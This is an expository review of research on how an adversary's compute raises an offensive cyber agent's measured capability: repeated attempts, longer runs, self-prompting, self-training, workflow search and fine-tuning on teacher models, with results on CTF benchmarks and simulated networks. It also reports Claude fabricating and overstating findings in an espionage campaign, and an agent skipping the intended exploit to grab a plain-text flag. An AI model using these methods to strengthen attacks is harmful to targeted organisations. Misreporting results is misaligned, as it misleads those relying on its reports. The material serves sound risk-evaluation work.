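# Dynamic risk assessment of offensive cyber agents: how an adversary's compute changes measured capability

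## The paper's claim and how it defines the adversary

An offensive cyber agent is a language model with software tools that let it probe computer systems for weaknesses and exploit them. AI companies and government institutes test such agents, usually before a new model's release, to judge how much the model could help an attacker. Most of these tests are static evaluations, in which the evaluators choose one model, one set of tools and one limit on effort, then report the share of tasks that this combination solves. A dynamic risk assessment instead measures how far an adversary could improve the agent within a stated budget of computing power.

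In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that static evaluations understate the risk because an attacker can modify the agent that the evaluators tested. In their experiments, 8 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor) were enough to raise an agent's score on a benchmark of beginners' hacking exercises by more than 40% of its starting score. The agent had no outside help. In a blog post about the work, *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei estimates the cost at about $36.

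Boyi Wei, Benedikt Stroebl, Jiacen Xu, Joie Zhang, Zhou Li and Peter Henderson, who leads the POLARIS Lab at Princeton University, posted the paper as a preprint in May 2025. That year they presented it at two workshops at the machine learning conference ICML, one on computer-use agents and the other on reliable and responsible foundation models. They published the final version in the datasets and benchmarks track of the NeurIPS conference. The evaluations they criticise date from late 2024 and early 2025.

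### What earlier evaluations varied

Most cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security exercises whose answer is a hidden string called the flag. In one easy task, the agent must decrypt a text file to reveal the flag. A language model alone can only produce text, so evaluators build a program around it, called the agent scaffolding, that turns its text into actions.

The US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describe the usual agent loop in their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt with the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replies with a command, which the scaffolding runs in an isolated environment. The scaffolding then adds the output to the record and sends the prompt again, until the agent submits the right flag or runs out of steps. A checker automatically compares the submitted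 string with the correct one.

The score depends on the limits chosen for this loop. The US institute tested o1 on the 40 tasks in Cybench, a benchmark drawn from professional-level competitions. It gave o1 ten attempts at each task, with up to 100 messages per attempt. On average, o1 solved 34.5% of the tasks in a single attempt, but it solved 45% when one success in ten attempts was enough. The model, tools and prompts were the same for both figures.

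Wei and colleagues tabulate the settings of recent audits. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the reported score is pass@12, the probability that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is pass@30, and the institutes' test of o1 allowed up to 100 rounds of interaction. The evaluators' own documents confirm these entries and add small details. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes 16 attempts per exercise, from which the company computed pass@12. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives pass@30 for most challenges but pass@5 for its large simulated networks.

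These evaluators varied repetition and length. None of their cyber results showed what happens when the agent revises its own prompt after a failure, trains on its own successes or redesigns its own procedure, and none compared the gain with the compute it required.

Calling these evaluations "static" is a little unfair. Staff at the two institutes ran the agents on a development set, read the results, changed prompts and environments, and then ran the full tests again. OpenAI tried custom post-training, scaffolding and prompting where it thought them relevant. The evaluators therefore did adapt the agents, but by hand, and then froze the result. They also acknowledged limits. OpenAI calls its scores a lower bound, and the US institute wrote that choosing interaction length and number of attempts more systematically, with cost comparisons, could represent real threats better. Wei and colleagues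 did something close to this five months later. Evaluation practice has also changed since then. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reproduces a chart in which the UK institute plots progress through a simulated network attack against a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

### Why hacking might suit self-improvement

An agent can improve itself only if it or the adversary can tell which attempts worked. Wei and colleagues call a signal that shows this a verifier, and argue that cyber tasks have strong ones. They add that attacks are profitable, so adversaries have a reason to spend money on improving their agents.

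The point about money is easy to accept, because $36 is small compared with almost any payout. Wei cites ransomware revenue of more than $1 billion a year, although that total does not show the return on any particular attack. Some attackers also have motives other than profit. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes intrusions against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was collecting intelligence.

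The claim about verifiers assumes more than it seems to. Wei writes in the blog post that "you either breached the system or you didn't". That is very nearly true of a CTF task, since the flag is right or wrong, but even there a correct flag does not prove that the agent has the skill the task was meant to test. In one of Anthropic's challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to exploit the intended vulnerability, then searched the machine's files and found the flag in plain text. This should concern an evaluator, though it would not bother an attacker. Anthropic reviews some transcripts in that category of challenge for false positives and false negatives.

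In real intrusions, it is less clear whether an attack has worked. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings in the espionage campaign and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to validate every claimed result, which Anthropic describes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the attackers' framework also confirmed some exploits automatically, through a signal that came back from the target system, which is the kind of check Wei and colleagues have in mind.

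*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied how a faulty verifier affects resampling for computer code. Stroebl is also an author of the dynamic risk assessment paper. Resampling means generating solutions until one passes a check. If the check never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that verifies mathematical proofs, more attempts can only help. If it sometimes does, accuracy has a ceiling that more attempts cannot raise. Suppose an agent truly solves a task in 5% of its attempts and produces a convincing false success in another 5%. Then half of the successes the verifier accepts are false, however many attempts the adversary makes.

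Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They used its short unit tests as the verifier and a much larger suite of hidden tests to judge whether solutions were correct. Weaker models produced false positives at higher rates, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with infinite compute. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison.

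The result applies only partly to hacking. The ceiling depends on the adversary stopping at the first accepted answer and never learning that it was wrong, but an attacker with a wrong password finds out when the login fails. The failed attempt takes time and may alert the server's owner. The verifier argument therefore works well for steps that can be confirmed automatically, such as decrypting a file, but much less well for open-ended goals, such as finding the valuable documents in a company's network. Almost all tasks in CTF benchmarks can be confirmed automatically.

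### What the adversary may do

In the paper's threat model, which states what an attacker has and can do, the adversary has an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change, along with its scaffolding and a fixed compute budget. The adversary gets feedback only from the verifier, with no stronger model to learn from and no human expert to give hints.

Wei and colleagues apply the rule strictly. When they have the agent redesign its own workflow, the same model proposes the designs and does the hacking. When they train the agent on its own successes, they follow an existing method called STaR but leave out the stage that gives the model hints about problems it failed.

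They exclude outside help because less sophisticated adversaries can also use methods that need no expert knowledge. The restriction also ensures that any gain comes from compute and the agent's own experience, not from a better model.

It also makes the adversary weaker than many real ones. Wei and colleagues say they did not try web browsing, prompts that a person edits after studying the failures, or reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on rewards for success. The most obvious omission is switching to a stronger model, which a real attacker can do. The espionage group did roughly this by using Anthropic's commercial product Claude Code. But those attackers could not freely retrain the model's weights, and Anthropic could ban their accounts, whereas no developer can ban someone running a downloaded model. The threat model fits open-weight models best, and to a lesser degree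 commercial models that customers may fine-tune.

The adversary's options also depend on the target. A non-stateful environment is one that the adversary can reset or copy, so a failed attempt uses up only compute. For example, a thousand wrong guesses leave an encrypted file on the attacker's own machine unchanged. A stateful environment keeps the effects of the agent's actions. A company's live login server, for example, may lock the account after a few wrong passwords and warn the security team. Wei and colleagues treat the adversary as having one chance against such a target.

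Their experiments apply this distinction only in scoring. For stateful targets they report pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, and for non-stateful targets they report pass@k, with k as large as the budget allows. Both scores use the same resettable exercises, and no defender watches or responds, so the stateful figures account for the loss of retries but no other feature of a live target.

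### Two loops and five methods

Wei and colleagues describe an attack as two nested loops. The outer loop runs up to k attempts at the task. Each attempt starts from an initial prompt and runs the inner loop for up to N rounds. In each round, the model reads the history so far and chooses an action, the environment carries it out, and the result joins the history. The verifier then determines whether the attempt succeeded, and the outer loop starts another attempt only if it failed.

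Each of the five methods changes a different part of this procedure.

| Method | What the adversary changes | Type of compute | Usable with only one attempt at the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | k, the number of attempts | Deployment-time | No |
| More rounds of interaction | N, the length of an attempt | Deployment-time | Yes |
| Iterative prompt refinement | The initial prompt, after each failed attempt | Deployment-time | No |
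| Self-training | The model's weights | Adaptation-time | Yes |
| Iterative workflow refinement | The scaffolding's procedure within a round | Adaptation-time | Yes |

An adversary uses deployment-time compute while the agent works on the target, and adaptation-time compute beforehand, to improve the agent with practice tasks. Both come from the same budget, so GPU-hours used for training are not available for retries. An adversary can combine the methods, for instance by training the agent first and then running it several times.

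### The agent, the benchmarks and the score

The base agent is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, running in scaffolding from the NYU CTF project. By default it gets 20 rounds per attempt, and Wei and colleagues run 12 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each task. They sample the model's output with some randomness because repeated attempts would otherwise be much the same.

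Wei and colleagues use three benchmarks. One of them, InterCode CTF, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. They removed ten tasks: seven depended on servers that no longer worked reliably, two hid the flag in an image that a text-only agent cannot read, and one lacked a file. They divided the other 90 into 54 tasks for development and 36 for testing. To keep the two sets equally hard, they ran the base agent ten times on each task, sorted the tasks into five bins by success rate and drew from every bin. The development set therefore lets an adversary practise on tasks from the same competition and of the same difficulty as the test, an advantage the adversary would not have against most real targets.

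The other two benchmarks, the 200 test tasks of NYU CTF and the 40 tasks of Cybench, are far too hard for this agent. In a single attempt, it solves on average fewer than 7 of the NYU CTF tasks and fewer than 3 of the Cybench tasks, but over half of the InterCode test set. The headline result comes from InterCode, the easiest of the three. Cybench has since become too easy for stronger models. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model solved all 35 Cybench tasks it was tested on, with a pass@1 of 100%.

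The score itself needs some care. To estimate pass@5 directly, one could run the agent five times on a task, note whether any run succeeded, and repeat the whole exercise many times. That is wasteful. Wei and colleagues instead take the n rollouts they already have, of which c succeeded, and calculate how often a random choice of k among them would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

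Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. The fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. They then average the result over all tasks.

Suppose 3 of a task's 12 rollouts succeed. For k = 1, 9 of the 12 possible choices are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25. For k = 5, there are 792 ways to choose five rollouts, and 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. An agent that fails three times out of four would therefore usually succeed within five attempts, provided that the verifier can identify the successful one. At k = 12, the formula gives 1 for any task with at least one success, so the estimates become coarse as k approaches the number of rollouts. The formula also assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply to prompt refinement, where each attempt depends on earlier failures. For prompt refinement,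 Wei and colleagues count directly whether the agent has solved the task by a given iteration.

The paper estimates uncertainty by resampling the rollouts within each task 5,000 times while keeping the set of tasks fixed. Its stated reason is that every method faces the same tasks. That is reasonable for comparing methods on these 36 tasks, but it doesn't show how the results would change with a different 36. OpenAI uses a similar procedure and warns that it can make intervals too narrow on small datasets. US AISI and UK AISI instead calculated standard errors across tasks, and got 7.1 percentage points for o1's single-attempt score on the 40 Cybench tasks. On the InterCode test set, solving one more or one fewer task changes the score by 2.8 percentage points.

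## Measuring compute spent during the attack

An adversary can run an agent more times or for longer, which uses more compute without redesigning the agent. Wei and colleagues test both methods, and a third that changes the agent slightly by having it revise its own instructions after each failure. All three use deployment-time compute.

### Repeated sampling

In repeated sampling, the agent attempts a non-stateful target repeatedly, and nothing carries over between attempts. Wei and colleagues calculate that 8 GPU-hours are enough for up to 33 attempts at the whole 36-task InterCode test set, with 20 rounds per attempt. Later attempts use less compute because the adversary skips tasks that the agent has already solved.

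On average, the base agent fails 15.08 of the 36 tasks with one attempt at each and 6.99 with ten, so its success rate rises from 58.1% to 80.6%. In their appendix on failures, Wei and colleagues give 7.29 for ten attempts, which is their value for nine, but the 53.64% reduction they report alongside it is correct for 6.99. Most of the gain comes early, with the second attempt solving another 3.6 tasks on average and the tenth only 0.3.

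Wei and colleagues describe this slowdown with a formula from earlier work on repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024):

R ≈ exp(a·k^−b)

Here R is the expected success rate after k attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. At k = 1 the formula reduces to exp(a), so a must be negative for the success rate to be below 100%. b controls how quickly further attempts help. Wei and colleagues state that b is typically negative, which must be a slip, because k^−b would then grow with every attempt and the success rate would fall towards zero. For the success rate to rise, b must be positive, so that k^−b shrinks. They repeat the slip when they describe the slope as negative; it is positive and gets smaller as k grows.

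With a = −0.54 and b = 0.4, the curve passes close to the results for one and ten attempts. It gives 75% for five attempts, compared with a measured 75.4%. Going from 10 attempts to 20 would add about four percentage points on this curve. The formula implies that success approaches 100% as attempts increase, which is too optimistic if the agent has no chance of solving some tasks.

Repeated attempts fix some types of failure much more than others. Wei and colleagues sorted failures automatically, using rules based on how each attempt ended. Failures in which the scaffolding could not parse the model's output almost disappear, falling from 2.38 unsolved tasks after one attempt to 0.10 after ten. Failures in which the record of an attempt outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once (128,000 tokens here), fall only from 3.67 to 2.60. Those in which the agent gets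 stuck repeating itself hardly change, from 0.89 to 0.80.

### More rounds per attempt

Raising N, the maximum number of rounds, gives the agent longer to notice and correct its mistakes within one attempt. This also works against a stateful target, although the agent cannot return to an earlier state after a mistake.

Longer attempts use much more compute. The 8 GPU-hours cover 33 attempts of 20 rounds but only five attempts of 50 rounds. This is probably partly because the model rereads the whole record in every round, so later rounds use more compute than earlier ones.

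Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 30 rounds on all three benchmarks. The table gives the average number of tasks failed in a single attempt, with the success rate in brackets.

| Benchmark | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode test set (36 tasks) | 18.7 (48.1%) | 16.2 (55.0%) | 15.1 (58.1%) |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 38.0 (5.0%) | 37.4 (6.5%) | 37.5 (6.3%) |
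| NYU CTF (200 tasks) | 194.9 (2.6%) | 193.5 (3.3%) | 193.2 (3.4%) |

The paper states that more rounds significantly improve the score. This holds for InterCode, where tripling the round limit adds ten percentage points, but the improvement is hard to see in the single-attempt results for the other two benchmarks. On Cybench, the agent with 30 rounds solves on average half a task more than with 10, and does very slightly worse than with 20.

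The failure counts help explain this. As the round limit rose from 10 to 30 on NYU CTF, the number of attempts that ran out of rounds fell from 131.2 to 72.5. Failures from badly formatted output rose from 14.3 to 60.5, and failures from a full context window rose from 13.4 to 31.5. Cybench shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The extra rounds mostly changed how the agent failed. Wei and colleagues suggest that a long history overwhelms the model, which then drifts from the format the scaffolding expects. They also point out that a full context window becomes a problem when the scaffolding cannot shorten the history.

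Agents also waste rounds by repeating themselves. On one InterCode task with a 60-round limit, Wei and colleagues found that the agent produced the same output from the fifth round until the limit. They call this "tunnel vision" and count it when the agent issues the same command throughout the last five rounds before the limit. This would miss loops that end another way, such as by filling the context window, so the true number may be higher.

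On InterCode they also tried higher limits, up to 80 rounds. Single-attempt success stopped improving at 40 rounds, which took 2.53 GPU-hours.

### Iterative prompt refinement

In this method, the adversary uses each failure to prepare the next attempt. The model receives its previous advice to itself, the transcript of its latest failed attempt and the reason that attempt ended. It then writes a short note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffolding adds the note to the task description and starts a fresh attempt. Like repeated sampling, the method needs a non-stateful target.

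By Wei and colleagues' own budget figures, eight GPU-hours allow at most 15 refinement attempts, compared with 33 plain ones, so comparing the two methods at the same number of attempts favours refinement. Refinement also looks more compute-intensive than they suggest. They say it needs little extra compute because it adds only one model call per attempt.

Even that comparison shows only a small difference. These are the average numbers of InterCode test tasks still unsolved, again with success rates in brackets:

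| Attempts | Repeated sampling | Prompt refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.08 (58.1%) | 16.20 (55.0%) |
| 2 | 11.51 (68.0%) | 11.20 (68.9%) |
| 5 | 8.86 (75.4%) | 8.00 (77.8%) |
| 10 | 6.99 (80.6%) | 6.70 (81.4%) |

After ten attempts, refinement is ahead by 0.29 of a task, or 0.8 percentage points. Its lead is largest at five attempts, but is still less than one task. At one attempt, no refinement has happened yet and both columns measure the same base agent, so the 1.12-task difference between them is noise. Wei and colleagues report that refinement cut failures by 58.6% and repeated sampling by 53.64%, but much of that difference arises because the refinement runs started with more failures.

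The agent probably made fewer formatting errors because it had more chances, whatever its prompt said, although they also credit refinement with the improvement. Over ten attempts, format failures fell from 2.90 to 0.20 with refinement and from 2.38 to 0.10 with plain repetition, which gave the agent no advice. The number of tasks on which it ran out of rounds also fell, from 7.3 to 3.1 with refinement and from 6.72 to 2.80 without it, probably for the same reason.

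Refinement depends on the model diagnosing its own mistakes, and a model that cannot solve a task may not know why it failed. Wei and colleagues give an example in which the agent solves a decryption exercise after advising itself to stop brute-force guessing and build possible keys from common words. They present this as the agent reaching the answer by following its own instructions, but in the transcript it finds the answer by undoing a rotation of the alphabet, and its attempt to use a key fails. The advice to stop guessing may have helped, but a plain retry might also have worked.

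Refinement may still be useful, since the model in these experiments is fairly weak and a better one might write better advice. The results show that an agent given several attempts is much more capable than its single-attempt score suggests, but they are much weaker evidence that the agent learns from its failures.

### Larger budgets and newer models

Raising the limit above 40 rounds did not help the agent in these experiments. More recent models have benefited from higher limits, according to evidence mainly from the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

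AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that AISI ran alongside the company Irregular. Each organization used its own private tasks and compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so steady gains require exponentially more compute. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit still cost about $10 on average, and always less than $60.

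These budgets are far larger than the one at which the 2025 agent levelled off. With a context window of 128,000 tokens, 40 rounds can use at most about 5 million tokens, and most attempts would use far fewer because the record starts out short.

The scaffolding also differed. AISI used compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the agent can continue without filling its context window. Wei and colleagues' agent failed when its window filled up. AISI says it cannot tell exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffolding and how much from the models, although newer models gained more with the same type of scaffolding. The 40-round plateau is therefore a result about one model in one scaffolding. Compaction might have raised it, but would not necessarily have stopped the agent from repeating itself.

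In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 CTF tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The oldest, OpenAI's o3, came out in April 2025, a month before Wei and colleagues posted their preprint, so some models of that period could evidently already use a large budget if their scaffolding allowed it.

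The two papers use "stateful" differently, which could mislead a reader who compares them. McFadyen and colleagues call a benchmark stateful when the environment persists from step to step within an attempt, so that a file the agent creates in one round is still there in the next. Wei and colleagues call a target stateful when it keeps the effects of a failed attempt. A CTF task in a container that the evaluator can restart is stateful by the first definition and non-stateful by the second. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across parallel attempts helped least on stateful benchmarks. That finding comes from software and mathematics tasks, all of which the evaluators could restart, and does not concern live targets that allow only one try.

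AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The increase required no particular skill from the person running the agent. Better models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. The best single attempt reached step 22. In a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest models averaged no more than 1.4 steps.

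Those results soon became outdated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Neither network had active defenders, and the agent started with network access.

The token budget also affects the 80% time horizon, which AISI uses to track progress over time. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that for the best models this horizon rises from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. It rises because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions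 on one that takes an hour. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including some that the model could have finished.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task AISI had tested directly. AISI wrote at the time that removing the 2.5-million-token limit made success rates too high to calculate a horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models across years, and accepts that the scores understate what the models can do.

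That is a sensible reason to use a fixed budget, but it can distort the trend in measured capability as well as the level. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models benefited more from the extra tokens.

### Raising the limits until the curve flattens

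Wei and colleagues propose that evaluators should, at minimum, state the number of attempts and rounds, increase both until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped. A single score at a chosen limit does not meet this standard, because a reader cannot tell whether more attempts or rounds would have raised it.

McFadyen and colleagues offer a simple numerical check, which compares the score at the largest budget tested with the score at half that budget:

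growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, gives the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. They describe growth as weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase. The exact threshold is a convention, but the calculation lets another evaluator check a claim that growth is "flat".

By this measure, Wei and colleagues' curves for repeated attempts are not flat after ten attempts. Between five and ten attempts, repeated sampling improves from 75.4% to 80.6%, or about 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The rate for prompt refinement is about 12 points. The plateau they report at 40 rounds is better supported because they tested limits up to 80, but it applies to single attempts on InterCode. They stopped at 30 rounds on the two harder benchmarks.

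A small benchmark also makes it hard to show that scores stay flat as compute increases. The two measurements of the base agent on InterCode differed by 3.1 percentage points. To rule out a gain of one point, an evaluator would need many repeated runs, and preferably more tasks.

A larger problem with the rule is that recent models' curves may not flatten at any budget the evaluator can test. AISI therefore reports the whole curve and treats the final score as a lower bound. It is also trying to predict results at high budgets from runs at lower budgets, but describes that as an open question.

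McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can flatten because of the test's limits on turns or time. The scaffolding can also cause a plateau, so evaluators should look at how the agent failed before they attribute the plateau to the model. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with 30 rounds on NYU CTF, 92 of the 193 failures came from badly formatted output or a full context window, problems that an adversary might fix without a better model.

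## Measuring compute spent before the attack

Against a stateful target, where retries are impossible, an attacker can only give the agent more rounds or improve it beforehand. Wei and colleagues therefore expect adversaries to improve the agent as much as they can on practice tasks and then attack once. They test self-training and workflow refinement as two ways to use adaptation-time compute.

Both methods need practice tasks that resemble the target. Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could first study the target (reconnaissance) and then build copies that behave like it. The 54 InterCode development tasks serve as these copies in their experiments. Wei and colleagues expect preparation to produce skills that work on many targets, whereas a retry helps with only one. But the practice tasks match the test so closely that the results provide little evidence about whether those skills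 transfer to a different kind of target.

### Self-training

Wei and colleagues ran the base agent once on the development tasks and kept the 33 attempts that found the flag. They then fine-tuned the model on these attempts, adjusting its weights to make similar output more likely. They trained one version for five epochs, or passes through the 33 attempts, and another for ten.

Because the method discards failed attempts, the model trains only on solutions to tasks it could already solve. It can still become more consistent by reusing successful approaches more often. However, its attempts may become too similar. If ten attempts follow the same plan, the last nine add very little to the chance of solving the task.

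In the main text, Wei and colleagues report that the five-epoch model beat the base model on the test set for every number of attempts k. They call this surprising because they used so few examples. The ten-epoch model had a higher single-attempt score on the development tasks, but lower scores on both sets when given many attempts. They attribute the lower scores to a loss of variety.

Their appendix reports a different result for the five-epoch model. On average, the base agent fails 16.2 of the 36 test tasks, the five-epoch agent 16.8 and the ten-epoch agent 16.6, which correspond to success rates of 55.0%, 53.3% and 53.9%. The average number of failures in a single attempt is 36 × (1 − pass@1), so the appendix and the main text should agree at k = 1, but they do not. Wei and colleagues describe the appendix as consistent with the main text and do not comment on the totals.

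The differences are too small to show that training made the agent worse, since the two measurements of the untrained agent were 1.12 tasks apart. But the appendix gives no evidence that training improved the agent's performance on single attempts, which are all an adversary gets against a stateful target.

The appendix also reports that self-training reduced formatting failures by 17%, from 2.9 tasks to 2.4. That was the result after ten epochs, although formatting failures had risen to 3.5 tasks after five. Cases in which the agent got stuck repeating itself had doubled after ten epochs, from 0.9 to 1.8, which fits the explanation about lost variety.

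### Workflow refinement

A workflow is the procedure that the scaffolding follows to turn the model's input into an action. For example, it might make the model write a plan before choosing a command. Wei and colleagues adapt a method called ADAS, in which a "meta agent" designs workflows for another agent. Here, the Qwen model fills both roles. In each iteration, it receives the earlier workflows and their scores on the development tasks and writes a new workflow, while its weights stay the same.

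The appendix gives these average failures on the 36 test tasks:

| Reason for failure | Base agent | After 2 iterations | After 9 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted output | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong flag | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Stuck repeating itself | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Full context window | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Out of rounds | 7.3 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All failures | 16.2 | 13.2 | 13.4 |

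After two iterations, the success rate is 63.3%. The base agent's rate is 55.0% in this table and 58.1% in the paper's other measurement, so the gain is 8.3 or 5.2 percentage points. Either gain is larger than the 3.1-point gap between the two baselines. This is the best evidence in the paper that preparation alone can make a single attempt more likely to succeed.

Most of the improvement comes from eliminating formatting failures, which had caused the scaffolding to waste the model's answers. More attempts now run out of rounds, probably because some that used to end in a formatting error now continue to the limit. The new workflows may also have made the model better at hacking. Seven further iterations brought no improvement on the test tasks.

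The scores on the development tasks need more caution, because choosing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose an adversary tries ten workflows, each with a true success rate of 60%, and the measurements have a standard error of two percentage points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the winner would appear to solve about 63% of the tasks. With only two workflows, the excess would be 0.56 standard errors. A longer search therefore raises the winning score on average, even if the workflows never improve.

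Wei and colleagues run each workflow five times and average the results, which reduces the error but does not remove it. They then report the best average. They acknowledge that the development score is a weak signal and that performance varied substantially between iterations.

A separate test set solves this problem if the adversary chooses a workflow by its development score and only then tests it. Picking the best of several test scores would inflate the test result in the same way. The paper's cost estimate covers testing only the final choice, but its results caption describes evaluating each workflow and reporting the best average, so it is unclear which procedure produced the reported test scores. The scores of the two workflows in the table are less likely to be inflated, because Wei and colleagues present them as representative iterations and don't say they were the best.

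### A seven-figure training budget

OpenAI studied a much richer adversary before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of GPU time, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

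The cybersecurity training mainly used reinforcement learning, on 264 CTF challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels. Cybench was used to decide when to stop training, and a set of professional-level challenges was kept for the final test. The model could search the web, but sites containing solutions were blocked.

The trained model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored below OpenAI's o3 on every cyber evaluation. On five cyber ranges, four of them rated easy, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

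Wallace and colleagues tried other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. Fine-tuning on successful attempts by a precursor to o3 did not help, even after gpt-oss reworded them. A scaffold that generated several possible actions at each step and had the model choose one brought only minor gains. The team also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They consider that many attempts feasible for a well-funded attacker working offline, but likely to deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

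They give several reasons for the small gain. In biology, much of the improvement came from web browsing and from training the model not to refuse requests. In the cyber tests, the original model never refused, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, so they were not surprised that more practice on CTF tasks added little.

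The result is not a firm upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and their scaffolding simple, and that more elaborate scaffolding has helped in other work. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release, but OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to changes feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" cyber capability, the company's threshold for a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm.

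The comparison with o3 also became outdated quickly, so the small gain from training is the more lasting finding. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* gives CTF scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

### Learning from stronger models

Other teams have reported much larger gains from training on successful attempts by stronger "teacher" models. Wei and colleagues' threat model excludes this method.

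In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with 6,188 write-ups in which human competitors explain how they solved CTF challenges. The team had no working copies of the challenges, so it used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 to simulate them. One instance played the hacker, and another, which could see the write-up and give hints, imitated the computer's responses. This produced 9,464 usable attempts for training. Qwen3-32B solved 22.0% of 323 tasks from InterCode, NYU CTF and Cybench before training on these attempts, and 33.4% after.

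*Cyber-Zero* also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the model that Wei and colleagues used. The paper lists it as Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the team's next paper gives identical scores under the full name. After training, the model's success rate on InterCode rose from 68.1% to 71.4%, or three more tasks out of 91, and its average across the three benchmarks rose by 4.6 percentage points. The scaffolding and task selection differed from the Princeton experiment. Still, 9,464 attempts prepared with a stronger model and human solutions added so little on InterCode that a large gain from 33 of the model's own attempts would be surprising.

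The team's next paper, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used real environments. The team assembled 658 working challenges and had two teacher models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt them. When a write-up was available, they gave it to the teacher as a hint and later removed it from the recorded attempt. Training on only 486 successful attempts improved Qwen3-32B from 22.0% to 31.9%. This is nearly the gain in *Cyber-Zero* with about a twentieth of the data, which suggests that checking attempts in a real environment makes each one more useful for training.

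The largest gains come from *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026), in which a seven-person independent team fine-tuned three open-weight Qwen models on 164,269 attempts. Most of the training material came from stronger teacher models, with some help from human experts. The team tested the fine-tuned models on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must write an input that triggers a known vulnerability in real open-source software.

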